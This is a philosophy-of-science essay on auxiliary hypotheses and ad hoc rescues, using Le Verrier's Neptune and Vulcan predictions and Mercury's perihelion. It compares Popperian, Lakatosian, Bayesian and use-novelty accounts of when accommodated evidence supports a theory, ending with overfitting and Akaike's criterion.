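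Every separate test has auxiliary hypotheses of its own, so a determined holist will say that the problem has only moved. Rowbottom (2010), in *Corroboration and Auxiliary Hypotheses*, answers on behalf of Karl Popper's followers that auxiliary hypotheses have their own records of passing and failing tests, which scientists can use in deciding what to blame. These records don't make any auxiliary hypothesis certain, but a check can be useful without being certain, as long as it doesn't assume the claim in dispute and isn't likely to go wrong in the same way as the original test. The muon comparison met both conditions, since it didn't rely on the speed of neutrinos and LVD had its own timing system. OPERA's first repeat, which used short pulses, met only the first condition.

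## When does an added hypothesis rescue a theory, and when does it weaken it?

After scientists blame an auxiliary hypothesis for a failed prediction, they usually need to replace it. An added hypothesis is an auxiliary hypothesis that they introduce after the failure in order to remove the conflict. OPERA's physicists had found a loose fibre, but often nobody has yet found the cause of the failed prediction, and the added hypothesis is a guess about what it is.

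Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus and Mercury strayed from the paths calculated using Newton's law of gravitation. In both cases, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier tried to save the law by proposing that an unseen planet was pulling on the one that strayed. The planet he proposed to explain Uranus's motion turned out to be Neptune, but Vulcan, which he proposed to explain Mercury's, doesn't exist.

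### Neptune and Vulcan

By the mid-1840s Uranus was more than a minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) from its calculated position, far more than observational error could explain. The calculation assumed that the Sun and the known planets were the only large bodies pulling on it. Friedrich Bessel had suggested in the 1820s that gravity might act differently on different bodies, but experiments counted against this, and astronomers had dropped the idea by the 1840s. Le Verrier and the English mathematician John Couch Adams, working independently, kept Newton's law of gravity and gave up the assumption about other bodies.

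A planet further out would pull Uranus forward while Uranus was catching up with it, and back once Uranus had passed. The timing of the errors therefore showed roughly where the planet had to be. Le Verrier sent a predicted position for the planet to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Krajnović describes in *The contrivance of Neptune* how Galle's colleague Heinrich d'Arrest suggested using a new star chart, and how Galle read out the positions of stars while d'Arrest checked them against it. That night, 23 September 1846, they found an object that was not on the chart, less than a degree from Le Verrier's predicted position.

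Other astronomers had seen Neptune without recognising it. APS News' *September 23, 1846* (2020) lists Galileo in 1612 and 1613, Jérôme Lalande in 1795 and John Herschel in 1830. Astronomers soon used old records to work out the planet's real orbit, which differed from the one Le Verrier had calculated. He had put Neptune about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the real distance is 30 times, and had given it about twice its actual mass. A heavier planet further away pulls on Uranus much as a lighter, closer one does, so the two errors partly cancelled, as they had in Kepler's early model of Mars.

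A search could also fail even if the planet existed. According to Sky & Telescope's *Secret Documents Rewrite the Discovery of Neptune*, Adams's predictions were inexact and kept changing, and the Cambridge astronomers who relied on them searched unsuccessfully for six weeks.

Le Verrier turned to Mercury next. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 he reported that this point was moving about 38 seconds of arc per century faster than their pull could explain. Simon Newcomb later raised the figure to about 43 seconds. At that rate, the excess would take more than 4,000 years to add up to the apparent width of the Moon. Le Verrier had proposed that a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, inside Mercury's orbit caused the excess.

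This time Le Verrier couldn't tell astronomers where to look, because the extra motion was a single steady rate that a heavy body close to the Sun could produce as well as a lighter one nearer Mercury. But in December 1859 he heard from a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, who had seen a small dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier calculated that the object orbited the Sun in just under 20 days and estimated its mass at about a seventeenth of Mercury's, far too little to explain the extra motion.

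Observers watched the Sun for further crossings, including one that Le Verrier thought possible in March 1877, and saw none. Two astronomers reported unknown objects near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody confirmed the sightings. Photographs of the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 showed no unknown body large enough to matter. The psychologist Samuel Gershman notes in *How to never be wrong* (2018) that Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan existed. General relativity later explained Mercury's extra motion without another planet.

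### What is wrong with an ad hoc hypothesis?

People often call a hypothesis ad hoc if someone introduced it only to save a theory. Both of Le Verrier's planets, Neptune and Vulcan, were ad hoc in this sense. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, points out that this definition describes a motive and doesn't explain why anyone should avoid such hypotheses. Philosophers who use the term as a criticism therefore also need to explain what is wrong with them.

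Karl Popper called an added hypothesis ad hoc if it could not be tested independently. Such a hypothesis implies only the awkward result that prompted it, so the theory forbids one thing fewer than before. If the addition makes new predictions, the theory becomes easier to refute. By this standard, neither the Neptune hypothesis nor the Vulcan hypothesis was ad hoc. Each dropped the assumption that there were no other large planets and specified the mass and location of a new one, so astronomers could look for it. Vulcan, which was supposed to orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury, should sometimes have been visible crossing the Sun or during a solar eclipse.

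Popper's own example of an ad hoc hypothesis caused trouble for his account. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that bodies moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. The Earth's diameter would shrink by about 6 centimetres. Physicists, including Einstein, called the proposal ad hoc, and Popper said that it could not be tested independently. Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it could. The hypothesis implied that a suitable apparatus should respond to changes in its speed, and Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had already looked for this response without finding it. Schindler reports that Popper gave up the claim that the hypothesis was untestable but maintained that it was less testable than special relativity.

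Lakatos distinguished three faults in an added hypothesis. It may make no new predictions, it may make new predictions but have none confirmed, or it may not fit the guiding ideas of the research programme. He called a programme progressive when its changes lead to new predictions and some of these are confirmed, and degenerating when the changes only explain results that other people have already found. A guiding idea of Newton's programme was to explain disturbances in an orbit by the pull of other masses, so both planets fitted the programme well.

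Many philosophers treat the second fault as the important one, and say that a hypothesis is ad hoc as long as its only support is the evidence it was meant to explain. Schindler thinks this describes scientists' judgements badly. He cites Jarrett Leplin, who found no evidence that astronomers considered the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc, even before anyone had seen the planet. Physicists, meanwhile, had called the Higgs mechanism ad hoc partly because it contains many adjustable numbers that nothing in the theory explains. The discovery of the Higgs particle in 2012 showed that the mechanism was on the right track but didn't explain the numbers, so that reason for calling it ad hoc remained.

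Schindler himself proposes that a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if it coheres neither with the theory nor with accepted background knowledge. By "coheres" he means that they give a good reason to believe the hypothesis rather than its denial. Lorentz's explanation required the forces holding matter together to behave like electrical forces, and he admitted that he had no reason to assume this. Newton's theory, however, described planets pulling on each other, so Schindler concludes that the Neptune hypothesis was never ad hoc. He doesn't discuss Vulcan, but the same reasoning applies to it.

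The table applies each account to both planets.

| A hypothesis is ad hoc if... | Neptune | Vulcan |
|---|---|---|
| nobody can test it independently (Popper) | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc |
| it makes no new predictions (Lakatos) | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc |
| none of its new predictions is confirmed (Lakatos) | Ad hoc until 23 September 1846 | Ad hoc throughout |
| it does not fit the programme's guiding ideas (Lakatos) | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc |
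| it coheres with neither theory nor background knowledge (Schindler) | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc |

Only the demand for confirmed predictions distinguishes the planets, and nobody could apply it until someone had searched for them. Schindler was not trying to predict which hypotheses would turn out true, so this isn't an objection to his account, which allows a hypothesis to be both ad hoc and correct. For example, Copernicus had to place the stars enormously far away to explain why they didn't seem to shift as the Earth moved. He was right about the distance, although neither his system nor the astronomy of his day gave a reason to believe it.

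His verdict on Neptune has a weakness. He says that Newtonian mechanics gave good reasons to believe in another planet "given the irregularities" of Uranus's orbit, but part of the reason came from those irregularities, because the theory alone gave astronomers no reason to expect a planet there. The theory specified what kind of thing could cause an anomaly. Smid (2022) makes a similar point more directly in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, calling a solution ad hoc if it fails to meet the theory's own requirements for an explanation. An unseen mass met Newton's requirements in both cases. By contrast, Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that changing the exponent in the inverse-square law from 2 to about 2.00000016 could explain Mercury's motion, but the only reason to choose that number was that it fit Mercury's motion.

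Lakatos's standard of progress is also easier to meet than it looks. Mayo notes that Lakatos conceded that one can defend any hard core "progressively". A clever enough defender can keep proposing additions that make new predictions, and some of those predictions may succeed even if the hard core is false.

### How probable was the rescue?

Bayesians don't need a separate rule against ad hoc hypotheses. *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2018) quotes the Bayesian philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach as calling the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc but vindicated, though it objects that they get Popper's position wrong. Howson and Urbach judge an added hypothesis by whether it is probable given everything we know. An improbable one cannot help the theory much, because the theory and the added hypothesis together cannot be more probable than the added hypothesis alone.

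Strevens looks instead at the hypothesis that the scientist discards. On his account a rescue succeeds when the central claim *h* was much more probable than the discarded auxiliary *a*, and is desperate when the reverse held. We can see why by comparing the two simplest explanations of a failed prediction. If *h* and *a* are independent, and we learn only that they are not both true, then

P(*h* true, *a* false) / P(*h* false, *a* true) = [P(*h*) / P(not-*h*)] / [P(*a*) / P(not-*a*)]

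This is the prior odds on *h* divided by the prior odds on *a*. (It is also possible that both are false.)

Suppose an astronomer in 1845 gave Newton's law a probability of 0.95, and gave only 0.5 to the assumption that no unseen body was disturbing Uranus. *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* supports a low probability for the assumption, since it describes it as merely convenient at a time when astronomers knew very little about the region beyond Uranus. With these probabilities, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of keeping the law and looking for a planet.

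A rescue is desperate when the theory is improbable and the assumption we must reject to save it is probable. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Venus had nearly collided with the Earth in historical times. When critics asked why so few peoples had recorded it, he suggested that humanity suffered from collective amnesia. If we give his theory a probability of 0.05, and the assumption that people would remember such an event a probability of 0.95, then a false theory with normal memory is 361 times as probable as a true theory with collective amnesia.

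In Mercury's case, suppose the astronomer's confidence in Newton had risen to 0.98 by 1859. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn’t always the best astronomy policy* quotes Berlin Observatory director Johann Encke telling Le Verrier that Neptune was "the most outstanding conceivable proof of the validity of universal gravitation". The assumption that nothing large was orbiting inside Mercury's orbit deserves a higher prior than its counterpart for Uranus, say 0.7, because people had been watching the Sun for a long time. Heinrich Schwabe had looked for an inner planet crossing it on every clear day since 1826 without finding one. The odds in favour of the rescue are (0.98 × 0.3) / (0.02 × 0.7) = 21 to 1.

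With these invented but plausible numbers, Vulcan was a slightly better bet than Neptune. We can use Strevens's comparison to judge whether the rescue was reasonable to try, but not whether it would work.

Failed searches for Vulcan lower the probability of the central claim as well as that of the added hypothesis. The anomaly itself lowers the probability of Newton's law from 0.98 to about 0.94. Suppose astronomers then make five independent searches for Vulcan, each with a 50% chance of finding it if it exists, and all five fail. Before rescaling, the probability that Newton was right and Vulcan explained the anomaly starts at 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.294, and the five failures divide it by 32. The probability that Newton was wrong and Vulcan did not exist stays at 0.014. After rescaling, the probability of Newton's law is about 0.39.

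This is how a rescue can weaken a theory. The astronomer still gave the law a probability of 0.94 because he thought there was probably a planet, so each failed search takes away some of his reason for keeping the law. Real astronomers would have lost less confidence because they had other auxiliary hypotheses to blame. Some asked whether the Sun was slightly flattened, and in 1906 Hugo von Seeliger proposed clouds of dust around it, much as Lakatos's imaginary astronomer did. But each proposal needed a probability of its own before it could protect the law.

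If the search succeeds, we need to distinguish finding a planet from finding it where the law predicted. For Uranus, the anomaly lowers the law's probability from 0.95 to about 0.90. Learning only that some unseen planet is disturbing Uranus removes the problem without adding any support for the law. The probability returns to exactly 0.95, because the law and the planet's existence were independent.

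The planet's position could add support for Newton's law. Suppose Newton's theory gave the planet an even chance of being within a degree of Le Verrier's longitude, while a rival theory implied nothing about where it was and so gave it a chance of 2 in 360. The Bayes factor in favour of Newton is then 90, and the probability of his law rises to more than 0.999. This gives a Bayesian reason for Lakatos's interest in new predictions. The position doesn't help Newton's law against a rival that differs only slightly from it, because such a rival would have put the planet in nearly the same place.

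### Judging a rescue before the search

Le Verrier's two proposed planets looked alike at the time because he used the same theory and method for both, and discarded the same kind of assumption. The method also had a good record. As Smith explains in *Closing the Loop*, telescopes improved so much during the eighteenth century that the relevant evidence for Newton's theory became the small departures of planets and moons from Kepler's laws. Astronomers repeatedly showed that derivations from the theory agreed closely with these departures. Astronomers who found another unexplained departure therefore had good reason to look for another source of gravity.

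We shouldn't call the Vulcan hypothesis a bad proposal just because Vulcan doesn't exist. In *Theory Change in Science*, Worrall defends scientists who blame an auxiliary hypothesis "at least as a first move", and his most famous example is Neptune. His defence also applies to Vulcan, if we judge the proposal by what Le Verrier knew in 1859.

But Neptune was easier to test than Vulcan. Galle could look at one small area of sky, and if he had found nothing there, that would have counted strongly against Le Verrier's prediction within a few nights. Nobody could test Vulcan so directly. A defender could explain a missed crossing by proposing a tilted orbit, or explain the absence of a planet by proposing a group of smaller bodies. Popper thought ad hocness came in degrees, and by that standard Vulcan was more ad hoc than Neptune because a failed search would have counted less against it. Astronomers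 could assess that before searching.

They could also have paid more attention to the size of the effect. Lescarbault's spot made the existence of *some* inner planet more credible, but if it was a planet, it was far too light to explain most of Mercury's extra motion. OPERA's physicists avoided this mistake by checking that the loose fibre caused a delay of the right size.

It also matters whether scientists are proposing a hypothesis or accepting it. According to *Moving Too Fast*, a hypothesis is ad hoc when disconfirming evidence leads scientists to accept it into their theory even though the theory's core, the auxiliaries and the evidence do not together entail it. Newton's laws and the motion of Uranus did not strictly entail that Neptune existed, so accepting the planet in 1845 would have been premature, however good the reasons to look for it. By this standard, Le Verrier's mistake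 with Vulcan was to be certain that it existed. The account is strict, since scientists accept plenty of things that their evidence doesn't entail, but the distinction is useful for anyone who has to judge a rescue early, because a hypothesis can be good enough to justify a search long before it is good enough to rely on.

The quality of the search also matters. The unsuccessful search at Cambridge should have lowered an astronomer's confidence in Neptune only a little, because the searchers had poor directions. If such a search had a 20% chance of finding the planet if it existed, its failure multiplied the odds that the planet existed by 0.8. Fifty such failures would be strong evidence against the planet if the searches were independent, since 0.8⁵⁰ is about 0.00001, but not if all fifty covered the same wrong part of the sky.

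### Can it be rational to keep adding hypotheses?

Gershman uses the Bayesian treatment to explain why people's beliefs so often survive contrary evidence. He argues that even a perfectly rational person could keep a belief in this way, if they started with a strong prior belief in the central claim and were ready to consider auxiliary hypotheses that make the contrary evidence highly probable. Psychologists usually attribute the same behavior to flawed reasoning, such as wishful thinking. In Gershman's account, "ad hoc" hypotheses are simply those that have a low prior probability but fit the data very well.

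The argument also assumes that only a few auxiliary hypotheses have much probability (sparsity) and that each of them either nearly guarantees a given result or nearly rules it out (determinism). A surprising result then eliminates the hypotheses that ruled it out. The remaining hypotheses fit the result perfectly because of this elimination, although they may look as if somebody invented them to explain it.

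He supports this with a gambling experiment in which people chose between two mines and received either gold or rocks. In one condition, the experimenters told them that a tycoon would sometimes replace what was in the mine with gold. In another, they told the same people that a bandit would sometimes replace it with rocks. Rocks were therefore a reliable sign of a poor mine in the tycoon condition but not in the bandit condition, where the bandit might have put them there. People learned more from rocks in the tycoon condition. This shows that people take auxiliary hypotheses into account when they interpret bad news, but not that the hypotheses they bring to politics or religion are reasonable.

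Gershman claims only that people will resist disconfirmation if they reason in a Bayesian way from sparse and deterministic theories. He says that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings, that people almost certainly don't follow Bayes's theorem exactly, and that nobody has yet tested the account systematically by measuring people's hypotheses and priors independently.

There is also a mathematical problem with Gershman's assumption that the result had a probability close to 1 if *h* was true and *a* false. He gets this figure in his appendix by weighting the alternatives to *a* by their probabilities after the result, when only the ones that fit it are left. But Bayes's theorem requires the probability of the result before anyone has seen it. Suppose there were ten equally probable alternatives to *a*, each guaranteeing a different result. The defender of *h* could find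 an alternative to fit whichever result occurred, but each result had a probability of only 0.1 beforehand.

This difference can determine whether we should keep *h*. Suppose the priors are 0.9 for *h* and 0.6 for *a*, as in Dorling's example, and the result had a probability of 0.5 if *h* was false. If we use 1 for the probability of the result when *h* is true and *a* is false, the probability of *h* after the result is (0.36 × 1) / (0.36 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.88. With the correct figure of 0.1, it is about 0.42. An explanation therefore protects *h* much less when its user could have explained away ten different results than when it was the only one he had and he happened to need it.

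The protection also gets weaker as a defender adds more hypotheses. Gershman observes that conspiracy theories often need one tenuous hypothesis to support another. If a defender needs five added hypotheses, and each has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is about 0.03, even though each may seem plausible when he proposes it.

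## Does a result support a theory that was adjusted to fit it?

Once Le Verrier had added another planet to Newton's solar system, the theory implied the motion of Uranus that it had previously failed to predict. It would be odd to count that motion as a success for Newton's law, since Le Verrier had chosen the planet's mass and orbit to produce it. A theory *accommodates* a result if somebody built or adjusted the theory to fit it, and *predicts* a result if it implies the result without such an adjustment. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters, and have proposed three rules:

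- The time rule: a result supports a theory only if scientists discovered it after they had proposed the theory.
- The use-novelty rule: a result supports a theory only if nobody used it to construct or adjust the theory.
- The probability rule: the history makes no difference in itself, and what matters is how probable the result was under the theory and under its rivals.

Huygens wrote in 1690, in a passage quoted in Giere's *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, that a hypothesis can become almost certain, especially when we use it to predict new phenomena that experiments then reveal. In the nineteenth century William Whewell agreed, but John Stuart Mill thought that such successes should impress only the uninformed. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*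 (2018), he thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible.

### Mercury and the time rule

In November 1915 Einstein used general relativity to calculate how fast the closest point of Mercury's orbit should move round the Sun, beyond the motion that the other planets cause. The theory implies that in each orbit it advances by an extra angle (in radians) of

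6π*GM* / (*c*² × *d* × (1 − *ε*²))

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *d* Mercury's mean distance from the Sun and *ε* the eccentricity of its orbit. This comes to about 0.1035 seconds of arc. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the total is about 43 seconds, which is the figure that Newcomb had found and that Vulcan was supposed to explain.

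According to the time rule, this agreement gave general relativity no support, because astronomers had known about the anomaly since 1859. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, thinks this verdict is clearly wrong and that nobody has explained why the date should matter. The formula supports his view because it contains no number that Einstein was free to adjust. Astronomers and physicists had measured all five quantities in other ways. An anomaly of 60 seconds would have counted against general relativity, so the theory could have failed this test even though the result was already known.

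A new result also has a disadvantage, because the experimenter may know what the theory predicts. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, notes that experimenters who know the prediction have as much opportunity to go wrong as theorists who know the data. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues on similar grounds that accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated. For example, astronomers in 1859 could not have adjusted their measurements of Mercury to fit Einstein's theory, because it did not exist yet.

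The time rule causes trouble even for people who reject it. In 1980 Glymour pointed out that Bayesians seem to be committed to something very like it. Let *h* be general relativity and *e* the known motion of Mercury. In 1915 astronomers were certain of *e*, so P(*e*) was 1, and P(*e* | *h*) was also 1. Bayes's theorem then gives

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*) = 1 × P(*h*) / 1 = P(*h*)

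The probability of general relativity stays the same, so *e* doesn't support it. This is the problem of old evidence.

Howson and Urbach reply that we should use the probabilities an astronomer would have had if his knowledge had been the same but without *e*. Suppose this astronomer believed in Newton's law, expected to find some unseen matter near the Sun, and thought any extra motion from 0 to 100 seconds equally likely. He would have given a probability of 0.02 to a value within one second of 43. General relativity made such a value nearly certain, so the Bayes factor in its favour is about 50. It would have been the same if nobody had measured the motion until 1919.

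Worrall finds it extremely hard to make sense of what an astronomer would have believed without knowing *e*. An astronomer who had never heard of Mercury's extra motion would not have heard of Vulcan or Seeliger's dust clouds either, and it isn't obvious how much else we should assume he didn't know. This is a problem for anyone who wants an exact number. It seems much less serious if we only want to know whether Mercury supported general relativity at all, because any reasonable reconstruction of his beliefs would give the rival theory a wide spread of possible values.

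### What a used result can support

Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem the hypothesis was meant to solve. Worrall revised this to require that nobody used the fact to construct the hypothesis, a condition now called use-novelty. Worrall says the details of Mercury's orbit played no role in the construction of general relativity, so he counts the planet's motion as use-novel for that theory.

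However, in 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had used an earlier version of the theory to calculate Mercury's extra motion, and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43. Einstein later listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning that version. So he did use Mercury to decide which theory to reject, though not to set any number in the theory he kept. Worrall's more considered view avoids this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he asks whether a theorist *needed* the result to reach the theory, which we can find out without knowing what the theorist was thinking.

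Under the strictest version of the use-novelty rule, a result gives no support to a theory that was built using it. Giere defended this version in 1984, arguing that facts a scientist has built into a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it. Worrall disagrees, because using a result is often the only sensible way to find a number that a theory leaves open.

His example is the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. The wave theory implies that this light has some wavelength λ, but not what it is. A physicist can find out by shining the light through two narrow slits a distance *s* apart onto a screen a distance *D* away. Bright and dark bands appear on the screen, and if the first bright band on either side is a distance *X* from the central one, the theory implies that

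λ = *s* × *X* / √(*X*² + *D*²)

Suppose the slits are 0.5 mm apart, the screen is 1 metre away and *X* is 1.18 mm. The wavelength is then about 0.00059 mm. This measurement is excellent evidence for that wavelength if you already accept the wave theory, but it gives nobody a reason to accept the theory in the first place. If *X* had been 1.4 mm, the physicist would have concluded that the wavelength was 0.0007 mm and been no less confident in the theory.

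Worrall distinguishes two kinds of support. A result used to fix an auxiliary hypothesis gives *conditional* support to that version of the theory, meaning that anyone who accepts the central claim should accept that version. A result that gives *unconditional* support also supports the central claim itself.

Worrall compares the sodium lamp case with a notorious creationist excuse for fossils. Some creationists hold that God made the world in 4004 BC, much as it is now. They can explain fossils by following the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse and saying that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them. Given their central claim, the fossils are overwhelming evidence for this version of creationism, but they are no evidence for creationism itself. The physicist's reasoning about sodium has the same form, and Worrall thinks it is respectable only because she had independent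 evidence for the wave theory.

She can then use this wavelength to predict the pattern the same light should make after passing through a single slit. If the slit is 0.1 mm wide and the screen is again 1 metre away, the first dark band should be 5.9 mm from the centre. She did not adjust the theory to fit this measurement, so if the band is there, the result supports the wave theory as well as the wavelength. Similarly, the motion of Uranus gave only conditional support to a Newtonian solar system with an extra planet, but the discovery of Neptune supported Newton's law.

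A result can also support the central claim if it follows from it without adjustment. Mars usually moves eastwards against the stars, but sometimes it moves backwards for a while. In Ptolemy's system, where the Earth is at rest, an astronomer has to add a smaller circle to Mars's orbit and choose its size and speed to produce this effect. In Copernicus's system, Mars seems to move backwards whenever the faster Earth overtakes it. Worrall says the backward motion supports Copernicus's central claim but not Ptolemy's, even though astronomers had known about it for centuries before Copernicus.

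This depends on what counts as a natural auxiliary hypothesis, which was also the weak point of Glymour's account. Worrall concedes that the Copernican claim doesn't entail the backward motion by itself. One could assume that Mars makes a small loop each time the Earth passes, exactly cancelling the effect. He rightly calls this assumption monstrous, but he gives no general test for monstrousness. A Bayesian would say that the assumption is very improbable given Copernicus's central claim.

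### An example with ten settings

We can use probabilities to explain why the first measurement supports only a value for the wavelength, while the second also supports the wave theory. Suppose a central claim *h* has one adjustable number with ten equally likely settings. Each setting predicts a different one of the ten possible outcomes of an experiment. A rival theory has no settings and makes all ten outcomes equally likely. Before the experiment, *h* and the rival each have a probability of 0.5.

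The experiment gives outcome 7, so the defender of *h* chooses setting 7. The probability of this outcome given *h* is the chance that setting 7 was the right one:

P(outcome 7 | *h*) = 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10
P(outcome 7 | rival) = 1/10

The Bayes factor is 1, so the probability of *h* stays at 0.5. But the probability of the version of *h* with setting 7 rises from 0.05 to 0.5, because it gains all the probability that the other nine versions lose. This is what Worrall means by conditional support.

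Setting 7 made the outcome certain, but the factor of 10 applies only to the version of *h* with that setting, which began with a tenth of the probability of *h*. Applying the factor to *h* as a whole would repeat the mistake in Gershman's appendix.

Suppose setting 7 also predicts outcome 3 in a second experiment, and the rival again gives each of ten outcomes one chance in ten. If outcome 3 occurs, the Bayes factor is 1 / (1/10) = 10, and the probability of *h* rises from 0.5 to 10/11, or about 0.91. If any other outcome occurs, *h* is refuted unless its defender can blame another auxiliary hypothesis.

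The order of the experiments doesn't affect the support for the theory if each setting also predicts a different outcome in the second experiment. A physicist who did the second experiment first would use outcome 3 to choose setting 7, and then gain a factor of 10 from outcome 7 in the other experiment. Worrall says the same about light. One physicist might use a two-slit experiment to find sodium's wavelength and a one-slit experiment to test it, while another did the reverse. Each would fix the wavelength with one result and gain real support from the other. This also answers Alan Musgrave's objection that use-novelty makes the support for a theory depend on who constructed it.

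If *h* had a separate setting for each experiment, there would be 100 equally likely combinations. The probability of getting outcome 7 and then outcome 3 would be 1/100 under both *h* and the rival, and the factor would be 1 however many experiments one did. The same is true in Gosse's version of creationism, where God could have put anything in any rock, so knowing what he put in the first thousand rocks doesn't help us predict the next.

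Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, explains the advantage of prediction in a similar way. Suppose another theory predicts outcome 7 without any setting, and began with the same probability as *h*. Both it and the adjusted version of *h* fit the result perfectly. But the adjusted version makes an additional claim, so it had a lower prior than *h*, and therefore than the other theory. It is still less probable than the other theory after the result, and we can work this out without knowing which theory somebody adjusted.

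### Objections to use-novelty

Howson thinks the strict use-novelty rule is false, and gives a counterexample. Suppose an urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets a black one 300 times. She concludes that about 30% of the tickets are black, give or take 3 percentage points. She constructed this hypothesis from the draws, yet they are very good evidence for it.

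Worrall replies that the support is conditional. The draws support the figure of 30% if we assume that she is drawing at random from an urn with a fixed proportion of black tickets, but they don't support that assumption. His reply works, but it implies that Giere's strict rule is wrong. Nobody doubts the assumption in this case, so conditional support is enough.

Mayo's example is even simpler. She averages her students' scores on a college admission test and forms the hypothesis that their average is 1121. The hypothesis was bound to fit the scores, because she calculated it from them. It would be absurd to ask for further evidence.

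Mayo uses the example to find the error in Giere's argument. "The hypothesis was bound to pass" can mean that it would have passed whatever the data were, or that it would have passed whether or not it was true. Only the second is a fault. Mayo would have found an average that fitted the students' scores whatever they were, but she wouldn't have got 1121 if the average had been something else.

The same distinction applies to less trivial cases. After the bombing of the World Trade Center in New York in 1993, nineteen callers claimed responsibility within a day, all after the first news reports. Their claims fitted the facts because they had heard the facts, and they could have made the same claims without being involved. Investigators also built their hypothesis to fit a known fact. They found an identification number on a piece of the van that had carried the bomb, and used it to trace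 the man who had rented the van. But the number would probably not have led them to him if he hadn't rented the van.

Mayo contrasts such cases with a psychic who claims he can see a drawing inside a sealed envelope. When he fails, he adds that his power doesn't work while sceptical scientists are watching. This fits the failure, but he could have said it just as easily if he had no power.

Both sides have also claimed a historical case, the 1819 assessment of Fresnel's wave theory of diffraction by a prize committee in Paris. Giere says the committee gave more weight to the unexpected bright spot than to the familiar bands beside the shadow of a straight edge. Worrall says it gave more weight to the bands. Mayo thinks neither reading settles whether use-novelty matters, because the committee was impressed by how closely Fresnel's measurements of the bands agreed with his theory. In 115 of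 his 125 measurements, the difference was no more than a hundredth of a millimetre. Such close agreement would have been very improbable if the theory had been badly wrong.

These examples show that evidence used to adjust a hypothesis can support the adjusted hypothesis. It can sometimes support the central claim too, which counts against Worrall as well as Giere. In the example with ten settings, suppose that *h* allowed only outcomes 1 to 5 in the first experiment, with equal probability. If outcome 4 occurs, the defender uses it to choose setting 4. The outcome still favours *h* by a Bayes factor of 2, because its probability was 1/5 under *h* and 1/10 under the rival.

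Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, give an example from climate science. Katharine Willett and colleagues wanted to know why the air near the Earth's surface became more humid between 1973 and 2003. They compared a climate model that included human and natural influences with one that included only natural influences. Neither model fixed in advance how strongly the climate would respond, so the researchers estimated this from the humidity data. They then used the same data to argue that human influences had contributed, because no setting of the natural-only model fitted the data well. Steele and Werndl point out that Bayesians have no general objection to using the same data for both purposes.

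They also describe the special case in which Worrall's rule holds exactly. Two models each contain three unknown numbers, predict without random error, and start with equally probable settings. Three measurements fix the numbers in both models without changing the probability of either model. A fourth measurement then fits one model and refutes the other. If the models allow for random error, no single measurement completes the adjustment, and the data for adjusting can no longer be sharply separated from the data for testing.

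Use-novelty therefore fails as a general requirement, but it gives the right answer for Gosse's fossils, the psychic's excuse, and the first measurement of sodium light as evidence for the wave theory. In each case, the defender could have adjusted the central claim equally well to fit other results, and the claim made the actual result no more probable than its rivals did.

### Overfitting and held-out data

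To apply the probability rule, we have to know how many other results a theory could have accommodated. Often we don't know, and then the theory's history can be useful evidence.

In Patrick Maher's example from 1988, two people make the same claim about 100 tosses of a coin. The first watches 99 tosses, writes down the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and predicts heads for the next toss. The second writes down all 100 outcomes before anyone tosses the coin, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would have more confidence in the second person's prediction of heads. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so it is much more probable that she has some reliable method than that she guessed.

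Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. If both people now predict that the pattern will continue, we trust them about equally, because we can see for ourselves why the next toss might follow from the others. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Maher has not found any scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters. I think the probability rule can allow for Maher's case if the evidence includes the fact that the predictor made her predictions in advance.

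In science, a more common worry is that a theory has been fitted too closely to the data. Measurements contain random errors, so even a true theory will rarely fit them perfectly. A theory that fits more closely than a true one would be expected to has probably been overfitted, meaning that it fits some of the errors, which will be different in new measurements. Hitchcock and Sober suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a defective method only when scientists fail to guard against this risk.

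One way to guard against it is to penalise a model for every number that its user can adjust. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 that, under certain conditions, we can estimate how well a model will predict new data by calculating

log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

where *k* is the number of adjustable numbers. Suppose a researcher has ten measurements, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, and the best one misses the points by squared errors that add up to 8. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point. The logarithms are about −13.2 for the line and −9.2 for the curve, so the curve fits better. After subtracting 2 and 10, the scores are −15.2 and −19.2, so the line should predict better.

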